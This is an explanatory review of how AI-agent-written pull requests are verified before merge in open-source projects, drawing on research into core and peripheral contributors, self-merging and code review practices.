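# Core and peripheral open-source contributors as a model for who verifies AI-generated code before merge

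## How a change written by an AI agent reaches an open-source project

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. Much of it is hosted on GitHub, where each project has a repository containing its code and a history of who changed what. Outside contributors cannot change a project's code directly. Instead, they submit a pull request, a proposed change that others can discuss and test before someone with the authority to do so accepts or rejects it. Until recently, people wrote most pull requests themselves. Now they are often written by a coding agent, a program that uses a large language model to carry out a whole programming task from a written instruction. A pull request whose code comes wholly or largely from a coding agent is called an agentic pull request.

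How common agent-drafted pull requests are depends greatly on where one counts. Across GitHub as a whole, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, about 110 million, began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) took these figures from GitHub's annual report, whose totals generally include private repositories, so some unknown part of this is company code unrelated to open source. The 40% is also a minimum because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, as Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

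*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) scanned 5,682 repositories of the open-source packages that other software depends on most. It found an explicit marker of AI involvement on 5.32% of commits in July 2026, up from 0.48% in August 2025. This percentage is not directly comparable with the 40% figure, because a commit is one saved set of changes and a pull request may hold many. It also leaves out people who used AI without declaring it. Even so, the 40% figure is probably a poor guide to what the maintainers of an important library, the people who run it, see in an ordinary week.

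Research on open source has long divided contributors into a core, the few people who do a large share of a project's work, and a periphery, everyone else. Core contributors have typically spent years with the code, while a peripheral contributor may send a single fix and never come back. The question is whether this standing, which people earn through past work on the project, predicts whether agent-written code is checked before it is merged.

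### From instruction to merge

Suppose a program crashes whenever a user exports an empty file, and someone wants an agent to fix it. GitHub's agent, Copilot, is a convenient example because its documentation describes each step, though other agents differ in the details.

Somebody describes the crash in an issue, GitHub's name for a bug report or request, and assigns it to Copilot as they would to a colleague. The agent then creates a branch, a parallel version of the code that it can change without affecting the main one. It opens a draft pull request linked to the issue and adds commits as it works, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. A person can also start the agent by typing a prompt. GitHub explains that in this case the agent works only on a branch by default, so the person can review the result and ask for changes before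 any pull request exists. Other people on the project would not see that exchange in the pull request's discussion.

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to pursue a given goal. The surrounding software sends the model the task. The model's reply contains either a tool call (search these files, edit this line, run the tests) or a statement that the task is complete. If it contains a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. For the export crash, the agent might search for the function that writes files, edit it until the program compiles, and rerun the tests until they pass. The person can approve each action or let the agent run unattended.

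Once the pull request is open, continuous integration (CI) runs automatic builds, tests and style checks on the proposed change. CI takes the least effort of any check a project has, since no one needs to attend to it, but it is only as good as the tests, some of which the agent may have written itself. With Copilot, CI does not start by default until a person clicks a button to allow it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. This is a security measure, because the automatic jobs can have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub therefore advises people to inspect the change first, especially any edits to the files that define the jobs. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this approval step, which delays test results, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

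Next, someone may review the change. Copilot requests a review from the person who assigned it the issue. A reviewer can read the code, leave comments, ask the agent for more changes by addressing it in a comment, or push corrections directly. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a paper on a large collection of agentic pull requests, gives a simple example in which a human reviewer commented on Copilot's patch and the agent responded with a follow-up commit and a reply.

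*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged agentic pull requests, of which 288 (79.1%) showed no feedback loop and no commits from a reviewer. When review does take place, automated agents do much of it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that among agentic pull requests with any recorded review, 57.63% had reviews only from automated agents, 8.08% only from humans, and the rest from both.

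The last step is the merge, which adds the change to the project's code. On GitHub, merging requires "write" permission to the repository, which many peripheral contributors do not have. A project can also require a certain number of approvals from people with write permission, and it can require particular CI checks to pass. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators are exempt from these rules unless the project decides otherwise, and a required check counts as passed if its status is successful, neutral or skipped. Someone studying oversight from the outside therefore cannot conclude that every test ran just because a merge met every condition.

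### Three roles, sometimes one person

A change like this one involves three roles: instructing the agent, reviewing the result, and merging it. In the export example, three people who have never met could fill these roles, but often one person fills more than one.

A peripheral contributor without merge rights can instruct an agent, read the code it writes, and open a pull request, but someone else has to merge it. At least one other person therefore has a chance to review the code. A core contributor with merge rights can instruct an agent and merge the resulting code without involving anyone else (a self-merge), whether or not they have read it.

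If a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve it. This rule does not guarantee a second reviewer if the project does not require approvals, or if the person who asked for the change is an administrator exempt from the rule.

Self-merging appears to be the normal case. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter was also the merger in 77.51% of merged agentic pull requests and 57.63% of merged human ones, so most human pull requests were self-merged too. The true rate for agentic changes could well be higher, because some agents, such as Devin, open pull requests from their own accounts. If a person instructs such an agent and then merges the result, the submitter and the merger have different names, and the comparison misses a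 self-merge.

A reviewer no longer has to be human. In September 2026, GitHub began letting administrators authorise Copilot's code review to submit approvals that count toward a repository's required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Where it is on, a required approval does not necessarily mean that a second person saw the change.

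This complicates comparisons between core and peripheral contributors, because people with more standing in a project are also more likely to have merge rights. The overlap is imperfect, since a maintainer who stopped working years ago may still have those rights and a busy contributor may never have received them. Still, a researcher who compares the two groups is also largely comparing people who can merge alone with people who cannot. If core contributors' changes turn out to receive fewer outside checks, the reason may be that core contributors trust agents more, but it may also be that they can merge without anyone else's approval, even if both groups trust agents equally.

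### Verification and over-trust

Verification here means any act that could reveal a fault before merge, whether or not it does. The definition is deliberately broad and includes reading the code, running it, testing it, CI and review by an outsider. Approving a change without reading it does not count.

Over-trust means relying on code more than its reliability and the available evidence warrant. Showing that someone over-trusted code requires knowing both how much they relied on it and how much reliance was justified. A low level of checking shows only part of how much they relied on it, and doesn't show whether that reliance was justified.

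For illustration, suppose one agentic change in fifty of a certain kind contains a fault, a fault takes ten hours to clean up, and a careful reading takes half an hour. Skipping the reading adds an average of 0.2 hours of cleanup (ten hours divided by fifty) and saves 0.5 hours, so it is sensible to merge the change unread. If the change touches the login system, where a fault takes a hundred hours to clean up, the expected cleanup rises to two hours, and reading the change saves time on average even if it catches only one fault in three. Someone who still skips the reading because they believe the agent errs once in five thousand changes is over-trusting it, but their merge looks the same in the project's history as the sensible one.

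Maintainers can also check a change without leaving a public record. A maintainer may download the branch, confirm that the export works on an empty file, and merge without commenting. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* notes that its data may miss such checks. A merge without comments may therefore reflect negligence, a sound judgement about a trivial change, or a careful but unrecorded test. Robbes and colleagues similarly observe that people who let an agent run with full autonomy may be unusually trusting, or they may be careful developers who have an extensive set of tests and have confined the agent to a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do little harm).

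A lack of visible feedback on a pull request does not necessarily mean that the person who merged it was careless. In the hand-inspected sample of 364 merged pull requests, 29 of Copilot's 49 involved a feedback loop or a reviewer's commits, compared with one of 167 for OpenAI's Codex. Carelessness by nearly everyone who merged Codex's work is an unlikely explanation. It is more likely that the products differ in where the back-and-forth happens, with some of it finished before the pull request opens, or that people give them different tasks.

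Review speed is weak evidence of thoroughness for the same reason. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) found that projects reviewed and merged Codex's pull requests faster than human ones, and were concerned about how thorough the reviews were. The concern is reasonable, but they also found that agentic pull requests made fewer changes to code structure, and simpler changes ought to take less time to review.

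Conversely, visible review activity doesn't always mean that someone has verified the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* reports that, in the repositories it compared, 25.92% of human review comments on agentic pull requests were commands to steer an agent, compared with 1.63% on human pull requests. Some of those commands must have followed a close reading, but others, such as telling an agent to fix a failing test, require no reading. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect greater suspicion or just code that needed more repair.

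Reviewers' trust is even harder to study. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes a reviewer's initial trust from the evidence they require and how they check a change, and describes the differences between human and AI-authored pull requests on all three as insufficiently understood. A reviewer who distrusts agents can lack the time to check anything, while one who trusts them can end up checking everything because the project's rules require it.

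An uncommented merge is especially hard to interpret when a core contributor made it. Core contributors are presumably the people best able to judge a change at a glance and test it on their own machines, but they are also most often in a position to merge it without anyone else looking. Such a merge may therefore have had the best checking in the project or the worst, and counting these merges will not distinguish the two.

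## How researchers decide who is core and who is peripheral

The idea that a few people do most of the work in open source came from counting who had made which code changes. In *Two Case Studies of Open Source Software Development*, Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb (2002) found that a small group had made about 80% of the code changes in both the Apache web server and the Mozilla browser. In Apache, about 15 developers had contributed more than 80% of the code for new functionality. Apache's bug reports came from a much wider group, and the 15 busiest reporters sent in only 5% of them. Mockus and colleagues suggested that successful projects generally have about ten times as many people fixing defects as they have in the core, and ten times as many again reporting problems.

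In the same year, *Evolution Patterns of Open-Source Software Systems and Communities* (Nakakoji, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2002) described a project's community as layers, an arrangement now known as the onion model. The project leader is at the centre, surrounded by core members, who guide and coordinate development. Next come active developers, who contribute regularly, and then peripheral developers, who add a feature now and then. Bug fixers, bug reporters, people who only read the code and passive users make up the outer layers. People earn their place by contributing, and those nearer the centre have more influence. The evidence was fairly thin. It came from interviews at one Japanese company, SRA, about four projects its staff worked on, and the interviewers did not speak to the core team of one of them, the database PostgreSQL.

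*Core and periphery in Free/Libre and Open Source software team communications* (Crowston, Wei and colleagues, 2006) uses a simplified onion model in which people in the second layer submit patches and core developers review them. The 80% figure, however, measures who writes code. A researcher who identifies the core by counting commits and then treats its members as the reviewers is assuming that the people who write the most code also review it. Even the early interviews give some reason to doubt this. Nakakoji and colleagues reported that in GNU projects such as the compiler GCC, active developers outside the core improved other people's code before recommending it to the project leader.

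### Official lists, message counts and networks

Crowston and colleagues tested whether three methods of finding the core pick out the same people. They collected messages from bug discussions in 116 projects on SourceForge, a hosting site. The simplest method was to use the official list of developers on each project's page. The second was to rank people by messages posted and take the top few who together had posted a third of the total, a cutoff based on Bradford's law, a rule for finding the main journals on a subject. The third was to look for the core in the network of who had replied to whom.

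The network method comes from Borgatti and Everett (1999), in *Models of core/periphery structures*. Their starting point is a table with a row and a column for every person, in which the entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if persons *i* and *j* have a tie and 0 if they do not. They compare this with an ideal table, in which core members have ties to everyone and peripheral members have no ties to each other. In symbols, the ideal entry δᵢⱼ is 1 if *i* or *j* is in the core, and 0 if both are peripheral. For four people, with A and B as the core, the ideal table is:

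| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| **D** | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |

The basic measure of fit is the sum Σ *a*ᵢⱼδᵢⱼ, which counts the real ties that fall where the ideal table has a 1. Used alone, it would favour putting everybody in the core, so Borgatti and Everett instead use the correlation between the real and ideal tables, which is 1 when they match exactly. A program then tries many ways of dividing people into core and periphery and keeps the one with the highest correlation.

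Small changes in the data can move people between the core and the periphery. Suppose A and D had never dealt with each other. With A and B as the core, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.63, but with B alone it is 0.71, so the program now puts A in the periphery. A high correlation is also weak evidence that a core exists, because the program searches for the division with the highest correlation. A fair test needs a division chosen beforehand. Borgatti and Everett ran such a test on a troop of monkeys, guessing that the males would form the core, and found a correlation of only 0.206, which was not statistically significant. A researcher could use the same method to test whether the people with merge rights form the core of a project's discussions.

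For most purposes, Borgatti and Everett recommend measuring fit using only ties within the core and within the periphery, because researchers rarely have a good reason to expect a particular number of ties between the two. They also offer a version without a dividing line, in which each person has a "coreness" score *c* and the ideal entry is δᵢⱼ = *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ, so ties should be strong between two people with high scores and weak between two with low scores.

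On the SourceForge projects, the three methods often identified different people as core. Gaim, an instant-messaging program, had 1,521 participants. The official list had 11 developers, the message count gave a core of two, and the network method gave a core of three. Only one person was in all three groups. The project's support manager had posted the most messages (935), but the network method excluded him because he rarely wrote to the people it placed in the core. It included a user who had posted only once, because that user was linked to one of the busiest developers.

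The percentage of people that two methods classify the same way hides this disagreement, because any two methods will label nearly everyone peripheral. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two classifications match no more often than chance and 1 when they match completely. Across all the projects, kappa was 0.46 between the message count and the network method, but only 0.22 between the official list and the network method and 0.21 between the official list and the message count. Crowston and colleagues collected the official lists about 18 months after the messages, which may explain a little of the lists' disagreement with the other two methods. Bug discussions also leave out people who mostly write new features. All three methods found a small core, averaging from about 1.5% of participants by the message count to about 10% by the official list.

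### Agreement with what developers think

A decade later, Joblin, Apel and colleagues (2016), in *Classifying Developers into Core and Peripheral*, compared such measures in ten large projects, including Linux and PostgreSQL, and then asked developers who they thought was core. The researchers counted each person's commits, lines added or deleted, and messages to the developer mailing list, and set the cutoff for core at the 80th percentile. They also built networks connecting people who had edited related code or posted in the same email thread. One network measure counted each person's ties, another gave more weight to ties with well-connected people, and a third put people with ties to many separate groups at the top of a hierarchy.

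Measures taken from the same records generally agreed well, with kappas of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Agreement between code records and email was lower, though still better than chance. For the survey, Joblin and colleagues emailed 3,369 developers and received 166 complete responses. Each respondent saw the names of 12 people from their project and labelled them core or peripheral, and the majority label counted as the truth. This gave 163 people to compare with the measures:

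| Measure | Kappa with developers' own view |
|---|---|
| Lines changed | 0.36 |
| Commits | 0.39 |
| Emails sent | 0.42 |
| Number of ties in the code network | 0.47 |
| Number of ties in the email network | 0.50 |

The p-values published with these figures imply a standard error of about 0.08 to 0.1 on each, so the ranking is uncertain. But commit counts, the usual measure, clearly match developers' own view of who is core only loosely. Email did at least as well, plausibly because people see who answers questions and settles arguments. One respondent counted as core said they contributed less code than in past years but were still around to guide others.

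Joblin and colleagues concluded that the measures were largely consistent and valid, while Crowston and colleagues stressed that their own measures identified different people. The levels of agreement in the two studies overlap more than these conclusions suggest. Joblin and colleagues tested whether the measures agreed more than chance would predict, while Crowston and colleagues noted that researchers who sort text into categories usually aim for a kappa of 0.8.

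A measure that identifies core contributors better than chance can still be too inaccurate for a study of who checks code. Suppose core contributors check 80% of changes and peripheral contributors check 50%. If only 70% of the people a study labels core are actually core, and 20% of those it labels peripheral are actually core, the study will find rates of 71% and 56%. The measured difference is 15 percentage points, half the true difference of 30. A small difference between the groups may therefore reflect a poor measure of who is core rather than a weak effect. The same applies to older research on how a contributor's status affected the review their code received.

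### Who is in the periphery

Researchers count everyone outside the core as peripheral, and this group contains very different people. Pinto, Steinmacher and Gerosa (2016), in *More Common Than You Think*, examined 275 popular GitHub projects and found that 48.98% of contributors had made just one commit. These casual contributors made 1.73% of all commits. They therefore largely determine the results of a comparison that weights each person equally, but barely affect one that weights each commit equally.

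Even people who contribute only one commit send in code that somebody needs to check. Pinto and colleagues read a sample of 384 such commits and found that 30.20% fixed bugs, 28.64% corrected typos or grammar, and 18.75% added features. Maintainers mostly welcomed these contributions, though some complained about the growing number of reviews.

Commit records also leave out people who submitted pull requests to a project but never had one accepted, whom Steinmacher, Pinto and colleagues (2018) call quasi-contributors. This is a serious omission for research on verification, because when a reviewer catches a bad change and rejects it, its author may be missing from the data. Bertoncello, Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Pull Requests or Commits?*, point out that some studies identify casual contributors by commits and others by pull requests.

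### One project, four definitions

An invented project with ten contributors, 500 commits and 20,000 lines of code shows how much depends on the definition. Researchers might define its core as:

- the fewest people who together made 80% of commits
- the top 20% of contributors, ranked by commits
- everyone who owns at least 10% of the code, where a person owns the lines they were the last to edit
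- everyone with merge rights

The 10% cutoff for ownership is arbitrary, as any such cutoff would be.

| Person | Situation | Commits | Share of lines | Merge rights | Core by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Founder, inactive for two years | 190 | 22% | Yes | All four |
| Ben | Runs the project today | 130 | 30% | Yes | All four |
| Dara | Updates translations in many tiny commits | 90 | 4% | No | 80% of commits |
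| Farid | Wrote one large module | 30 | 33% | No | Ownership |
| Chloe | Reviews most pull requests | 25 | 4% | Yes | Merge rights |
| Elif | Paid to work on the project, started last month | 15 | 3% | Yes | Merge rights |
| Gita | Occasional bug fixes | 10 | 2% | No | None |
| Hugo | Occasional bug fixes | 6 | 1% | No | None |
| Ines | Added a small feature | 3 | 1% | No | None |
| Jon | Fixed one typo | 1 | 0% | No | None |

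Ana and Ben made 320 commits together, short of the 400 needed for 80%, so the 80% rule also puts Dara in the core. The top 20% of ten people is two, which leaves only Ana and Ben. Defining the core by ownership adds Farid to those two, while defining it by merge rights adds Chloe and Elif instead. Four of the ten people change groups depending on the definition. The 80% rule and merge rights agree about seven of the ten, but kappa is only 0.35, close to the figures from real projects.

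Dara's position shows a weakness of counting commits: the count depends on how people divide up their work. If Dara had saved the translations in batches of ten, there would have been only nine commits, and Dara would be far from the core. The 80% rule can also give a surprisingly large core when many people contribute a little. *Why We Engage in FLOSS* (2018) found that it took 41 people to reach 80% of commits in the JavaScript library Moment, but only three remained once each person also had to have made at least 5% of commits.

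A top-percentile cutoff is flawed because the size of the core depends on how many people contribute. If ten newcomers each fix one typo, the project has 20 contributors, so the top 20% grows from two people to four, and Dara and Farid become core without doing any more work. Under the 80% rule, the core stays the same because Ana, Ben and Dara still account for 410 of the 510 commits.

Farid owns a third of the code and presumably knows that module better than anyone, which should help in spotting faults there but may help little elsewhere in the project. Ownership can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. If Hugo ran a program that adjusted the spacing of every line, Hugo would become the last person to edit the whole project. Joblin and colleagues make a similar criticism of counting changed lines.

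Merge rights are the only one of the four measures that puts Chloe in the core, even though she does most of the reviewing. Anyone studying who verifies code would want to include her, but measures based on written code are likely to miss her. A count of review comments would include her, along with people who comment a lot because they need help. Merge rights also put Elif in the core, although she received them through her employer's agreement with the project and has had only a month to learn the code. She might be an excellent engineer, but core contributors are usually expected to be better reviewers because of their long history with a project, which she lacks.

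Only Ben and Ana are core under all four definitions, and Ana has not looked at the project for two years. A researcher could solve this by counting only recent commits. If the other nine people made all their commits in the last two years, excluding Ana's reduces the total to 310. Reaching 80% of that takes Ben, Dara and Farid, so Farid moves into the core because Ana left.

*Work Practices and Perceptions from Women Core Developers in OSS Communities* (2020) identifies core developers by the "truck factor", the smallest group whose sudden departure would leave a project in serious trouble. It found 1,954 such developers in 711 projects, an average of fewer than three per project. A later study of 9,427 agentic pull requests combines several measures into a single experience score. This makes the result less sensitive to the quirks of any one measure, but it also makes it harder to tell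 whether knowledge of the code, recent activity or authority explains a difference.

### Moving from the periphery to the core

In the onion model, people work their way inwards. A user starts reading the code to solve their own problem, fixes a bug, adds a feature, and joins the core after enough accepted work. Nakakoji and colleagues compare this to an apprenticeship, where newcomers learn by doing small but real tasks alongside experts. They add that many people stop partway or never want to go further. Joblin, Eckl-Ganser and colleagues later found that a hierarchy forms in open-source projects even when nobody assigns formal roles. Developers typically start outside the hierarchy, with loose connections, and join it as they gain experience.

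In *Exploring the Impact of Socio-Technical Core-Periphery Structures in Open Source Software Development*, Amrit and van Hillegersberg (2010) describe earlier research on GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, where volunteers joined gradually but hired developers became part of the community very quickly. Most newcomers to GNOME had also changed code before they posted a bug report, the reverse of the order in the onion model.

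Contributors also move from the core to the periphery. When the two creators of the image editor GIMP left college and took jobs, development stopped for more than a year because they had written nearly all of it. Joblin and colleagues found that core developers were more likely than peripheral ones to keep their position from one period to the next, but one respondent reported being sometimes core and currently peripheral in the same project. Researchers therefore need to measure each contributor's status at the time of each pull request. Otherwise, they may count a newcomer's change as the work of a core contributor because the person who submitted it later joined the core.

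Simple counts ignore how long this movement took. Joblin and colleagues note that, if the period studied is long enough, a hundred commits in one week count the same as two a week for fifty weeks. This probably mattered less when people had to write the hundred commits themselves. A newcomer whose coding agent produces a hundred accepted commits in their first week would now be core by commit count, and might own a good share of the code.

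## How insiders and outsiders were reviewed before coding agents

Before coding agents existed, many open-source projects let insiders skip checks that outsiders had to pass. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, read the review policies of 25 successful projects, then analysed the mailing lists and code histories of six: Apache, GNOME, Linux, the version-control system Subversion, the operating system FreeBSD and the desktop environment KDE.

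The projects studied used two main review procedures. Under review-then-commit, an author emails a proposed change (a patch) to the project's mailing list, other people discuss it, and someone adds it to the code once it meets the project's standards. Under commit-then-review, a trusted developer adds the change first, and the core developers are expected to read it afterwards. Nine of the projects allowed commit-then-review in some form. Outsiders could not use it, because it requires permission to commit.

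At Mozilla and MySQL, every developer needed two reviewers before committing, whatever their standing. At GCC and Linux, a developer needed approval from whoever maintained the part of the code they were changing. Apache and Subversion instead used a "lazy" version of review-then-commit, in which a core developer could post a change, set a deadline for comments, and treat silence as approval.

Where projects used both procedures, commits drew far fewer replies than patches sent in for review:

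| Project | Patches that received a reply | Commits that received a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Apache | 74% | 8% |
| Subversion | 97% | 8% |
| FreeBSD | 34% | 6% |

By custom, people replied to a change only when they had something to add, so a change with no replies may still have been read, as with uncommented merges on GitHub. If nobody replied, an outsider's patch was normally left out of the project, while a committer's change stayed in.

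Most of Apache's changes probably left no record of review. The data cover about 32,000 commits, 3,400 discussions of patches and 2,600 discussions of commits. Unless single patches often became several commits, at least four-fifths of the commits had no discussion on the mailing lists, either before or after they were made. So when people wrote all the code, insiders commonly made changes that drew no comment on the lists.

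Some evidence suggests that core developers read each other's commits. Half of the first replies came within about two to four hours, depending on the project. The number of replies also rose and fell with the number of commits, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 at Apache, Subversion and FreeBSD. Rigby and colleagues concluded that reviewers were probably keeping up, and that the process had not become the "commit-then-whatever" one Apache developer had feared. The correlations don't fully support that conclusion, because they would be just as high if reviewers had consistently read only a third of commits. A few people also did much of the reviewing, with roughly the most active 5% of Apache's reviewers taking part in 72% of its commit discussions.

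*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that most projects have since abandoned commit-then-review and that frustration with waiting for review is most common in teams of experienced engineers. On GitHub, however, merging one's own pull request without waiting for comments, as some core contributors do, is much the same as commit-then-review.

### Whose pull requests got accepted

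In *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub*, Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2014) used GitHub's records to compare insiders and outsiders on a much larger scale, analysing 659,501 closed pull requests from 12,482 projects. They counted people with permission to commit directly as insiders, and adjusted for factors such as the size of the change, whether it included tests, and the project's popularity.

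Insiders had 1.64 times the odds of acceptance of outsiders. Personal connections mattered more, since submitters who followed their pull request's handler on GitHub had 2.87 times the odds of those who did not. Including tests multiplied the odds by only 1.17.

Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, so these ratios sound larger than the differences in probability they describe. Projects accepted 72.3% of pull requests across the whole sample. Multiplying the odds at that rate by 1.64 gives an acceptance rate of about 81%, and multiplying them by 2.87 gives about 88%.

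Both results are less certain than the sample size suggests. The ratio for insiders was 3.90 before Tsay and colleagues adjusted for the project's age, team size and popularity, and adjusting for other factors could change it again. The figure for following may partly reflect contributors who started following a maintainer because the maintainer had merged their work, since the researchers recorded these links after the decisions.

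*An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model* (2014) analyzed 166,884 pull requests in 291 projects and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that pull requests received "no special treatment" based on where they came from. Projects merged pull requests from core team members and outsiders at almost the same speed, and core membership did little to predict whether projects would merge a pull request. Whether the pull request touched recently changed code was a much better predictor. A contributor's record did seem to matter for speed, since projects handled pull requests faster when the contributor had already submitted many.

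Part of the disagreement probably comes from self-merging. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Pull Request Decision Explained*, studied 3.3 million pull requests from 11,230 projects and separated those that submitters closed themselves from those that someone else decided. Submitters closed 43.6% themselves, and 85.7% of these came from core contributors.

When submitters decided on their own pull requests, core status accounted for 9% of the variation in acceptance that the model explained. When somebody else decided, it accounted for 1%. The odds ratio for core status fell from 1.26 to 1.13. In a smaller model that also included personality and shared employer, it was 1.02, too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect. (These ratios describe a change of one standard deviation, so they are not directly comparable with those of Tsay and colleagues.)

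Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, core contributors can merge their own pull requests, while outsiders who close theirs can only withdraw them, which counts as a rejection. A raw gap in acceptance rates is therefore poor evidence of favouritism. Second, reviewers seldom accept someone else's pull request simply because a core member wrote it. The second point covers only the final decision, not how carefully the reviewer checked the code. A reviewer might accept a stranger's change after an hour of testing and a colleague's after a quick look, and the data would record both the same way.

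The reasons for rejection also make acceptance a weak measure of how carefully anyone checked the code. Researchers in the 2014 study of 291 projects read 350 pull requests that their software had classed as unmerged. Projects had rejected 13% because the implementation was wrong or incomplete, and 53% for other reasons, such as a newer pull request solving the problem better or the project not wanting the feature. The rest had been merged after all or gave no clear reason. Faulty implementation therefore accounted for about one in five rejections with a known reason.

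Comparisons between employees and volunteers are also hard to interpret. *Who Gets a Patch Accepted First?* (Pinto, Dias and Steinmacher, 2018) found that in company-owned open-source projects, employees' pull requests were more likely to be accepted than volunteers' and got a decision sooner. Favouritism could explain this, but employees also know what the company plans to build next and can ask the reviewer before they start. A volunteer may write a good feature and still have it rejected because the company doesn't want it.

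### Better code or social privilege

There are two main reasons reviewers might have checked insiders' code less. Insiders may have written better code that needed less checking, or reviewers may have been more lenient with people they knew. In the second case, a fault in an insider's code would have been more likely to pass review than the same fault in a stranger's.

The best-known evidence that insiders write better code comes from security. In *Identifying the Characteristics of Vulnerable Code Changes* (2014), Bosu, Carver and colleagues searched 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and found 413 changes containing a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Less experienced contributors' changes were 1.8 to 24 times as likely to be vulnerable, but experienced contributors wrote most of the vulnerable changes because they wrote most of the code. For example,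 if insiders make 90% of changes and outsiders' changes are three times as likely to be vulnerable, insiders still produce three-quarters of the vulnerabilities, and a project that checked only outsiders' changes would miss them.

Bosu and colleagues found these vulnerabilities through reviewers' comments, so their count omits any that reviewers missed. Suppose insiders and outsiders write vulnerable code equally often, but reviewers catch 60% of outsiders' vulnerabilities and only 30% of insiders'. Outsiders will then appear twice as likely to write vulnerable code. Lighter review of insiders could therefore produce a ratio of 1.8 by itself, but it could hardly produce a ratio of 24, because reviewers would have to miss at least 96% of insiders' vulnerabilities even if they caught all of outsiders'. Experience probably does reduce vulnerabilities, though the lower end of the range is weak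 evidence for this.

Tsay and colleagues lean towards the other explanation. They suggest that a manager who knows the submitter may skip much of the evaluation, for example by assuming the submitter has already run the tests. They cite earlier research in which project managers were more lenient with contributions from developers they trusted, and note that skipping checks reduces the chance of finding flaws. This is a plausible reading of their results, but their data do not include how long anyone spent on a review or whether the accepted code worked. The same acceptance rates would result if managers had correctly learned whose code was reliable.

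Pull requests with many comments were generally much less likely to be accepted, except when the submitter had already participated a lot in the project. Tsay and colleagues suggest that discussions with newcomers are about whether to accept the change, while those with established contributors are about improving it. If so, counting comments is a poor way to compare how thoroughly reviewers checked the two groups' code.

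Rigby and colleagues modelled how many issues reviewers raised in each discussion. Doubling the author's recent activity in the project lowered the number by 1.8%, while doubling the number of reviewers raised it by about 46%. So the author's standing made little difference to how many issues came up once a discussion had started. But the model leaves out changes that received no reply, so it can't show whether insiders' changes were more often free of problems. Reviewers also raised fewer issues in discussions after a commit than in those before one, which could reflect better code, less searching for problems, or reluctance to reopen finished work.

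*Does Code Quality Affect Pull Request Acceptance?* (2019) measured quality with PMD, an automatic checker for Java code, instead of relying on reviewers. It found that the problems PMD detected in pull requests had no effect on acceptance. Many of these problems are matters of style or unused code, which a sensible reviewer might let pass, so this is not strong evidence that reviewers overlooked serious bugs. The paper also describes a survey by Gousios and colleagues in which developers associated a pull request's quality with its description, its complexity and how easily it could be undone, all of which can be judged without finding out whether the code is correct.

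None of these studies can fully separate the two explanations. The clearest test would be an experiment in which reviewers saw the same code, containing planted faults, under either a core contributor's name or a stranger's. Differences in how long they spent and how many faults they found would be due to the name alone. An easier method is to follow merged changes and count the faults discovered later, whoever finds them. If insiders' changes failed more often than outsiders' changes of similar difficulty, reviewers were probably too lenient with insiders. Matching changes by difficulty would be hard, because insiders tend to take on the more complicated work.

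Zhang and colleagues' comparison of who makes the decision best explains acceptance, because it shows how much of the insiders' advantage depends on merging their own work. Bosu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on code quality, and a real difference in skill is the most likely explanation for their largest ratios. Insiders' code was probably somewhat safer, and reviewers probably also examined it less, but nobody has measured whether the reduction in checking matched the reduction in risk.

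### How newcomers earned trust

Maintainers often know a contributor only by a username. In *How Can Contributors to Open-Source Communities Be Trusted?* (2010), the philosopher Paul de Laat asks how a community can rely on the competence and good intentions of strangers, and distinguishes three answers:

- **Assuming trust** means treating strangers as trustworthy without evidence. Wikipedia did this early on, when it let anybody edit.
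- **Inferring trust** means concluding that people are trustworthy from something already known about them. De Laat argues that early open-source projects inferred it from a shared "hacker ethic".
- **Substituting for trust** means adopting rules that make it less necessary to trust people, such as limits on who may change what.

De Laat ranks review rules by how much discretion they leave to contributors. Commit-then-review gives committers a great deal of discretion, while Mozilla's requirement of two reviewers gives everybody little. Most projects started newcomers under strict rules and relaxed them for people with a good record. In de Laat's terms, review substituted for trust until the project had enough evidence to infer trust.

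A good record involved more than code. Tsay and colleagues describe earlier research on Freenet, a program for anonymous communication, where successful newcomers followed a "joining script" of reading the mailing list, joining technical discussions and reporting bugs before they offered code. People who skipped these steps tended to have their code turned down. A similar study of the programming language Python found that newcomers also had to win over core members as allies.

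*Interpersonal Trust in OSS* (2023) found exchanges in pull requests that resembled "action-based" trust, which grows through fast and frequent feedback. Casalnuovo, Vasilescu and colleagues found that GitHub developers tended to join projects where they already had social connections.

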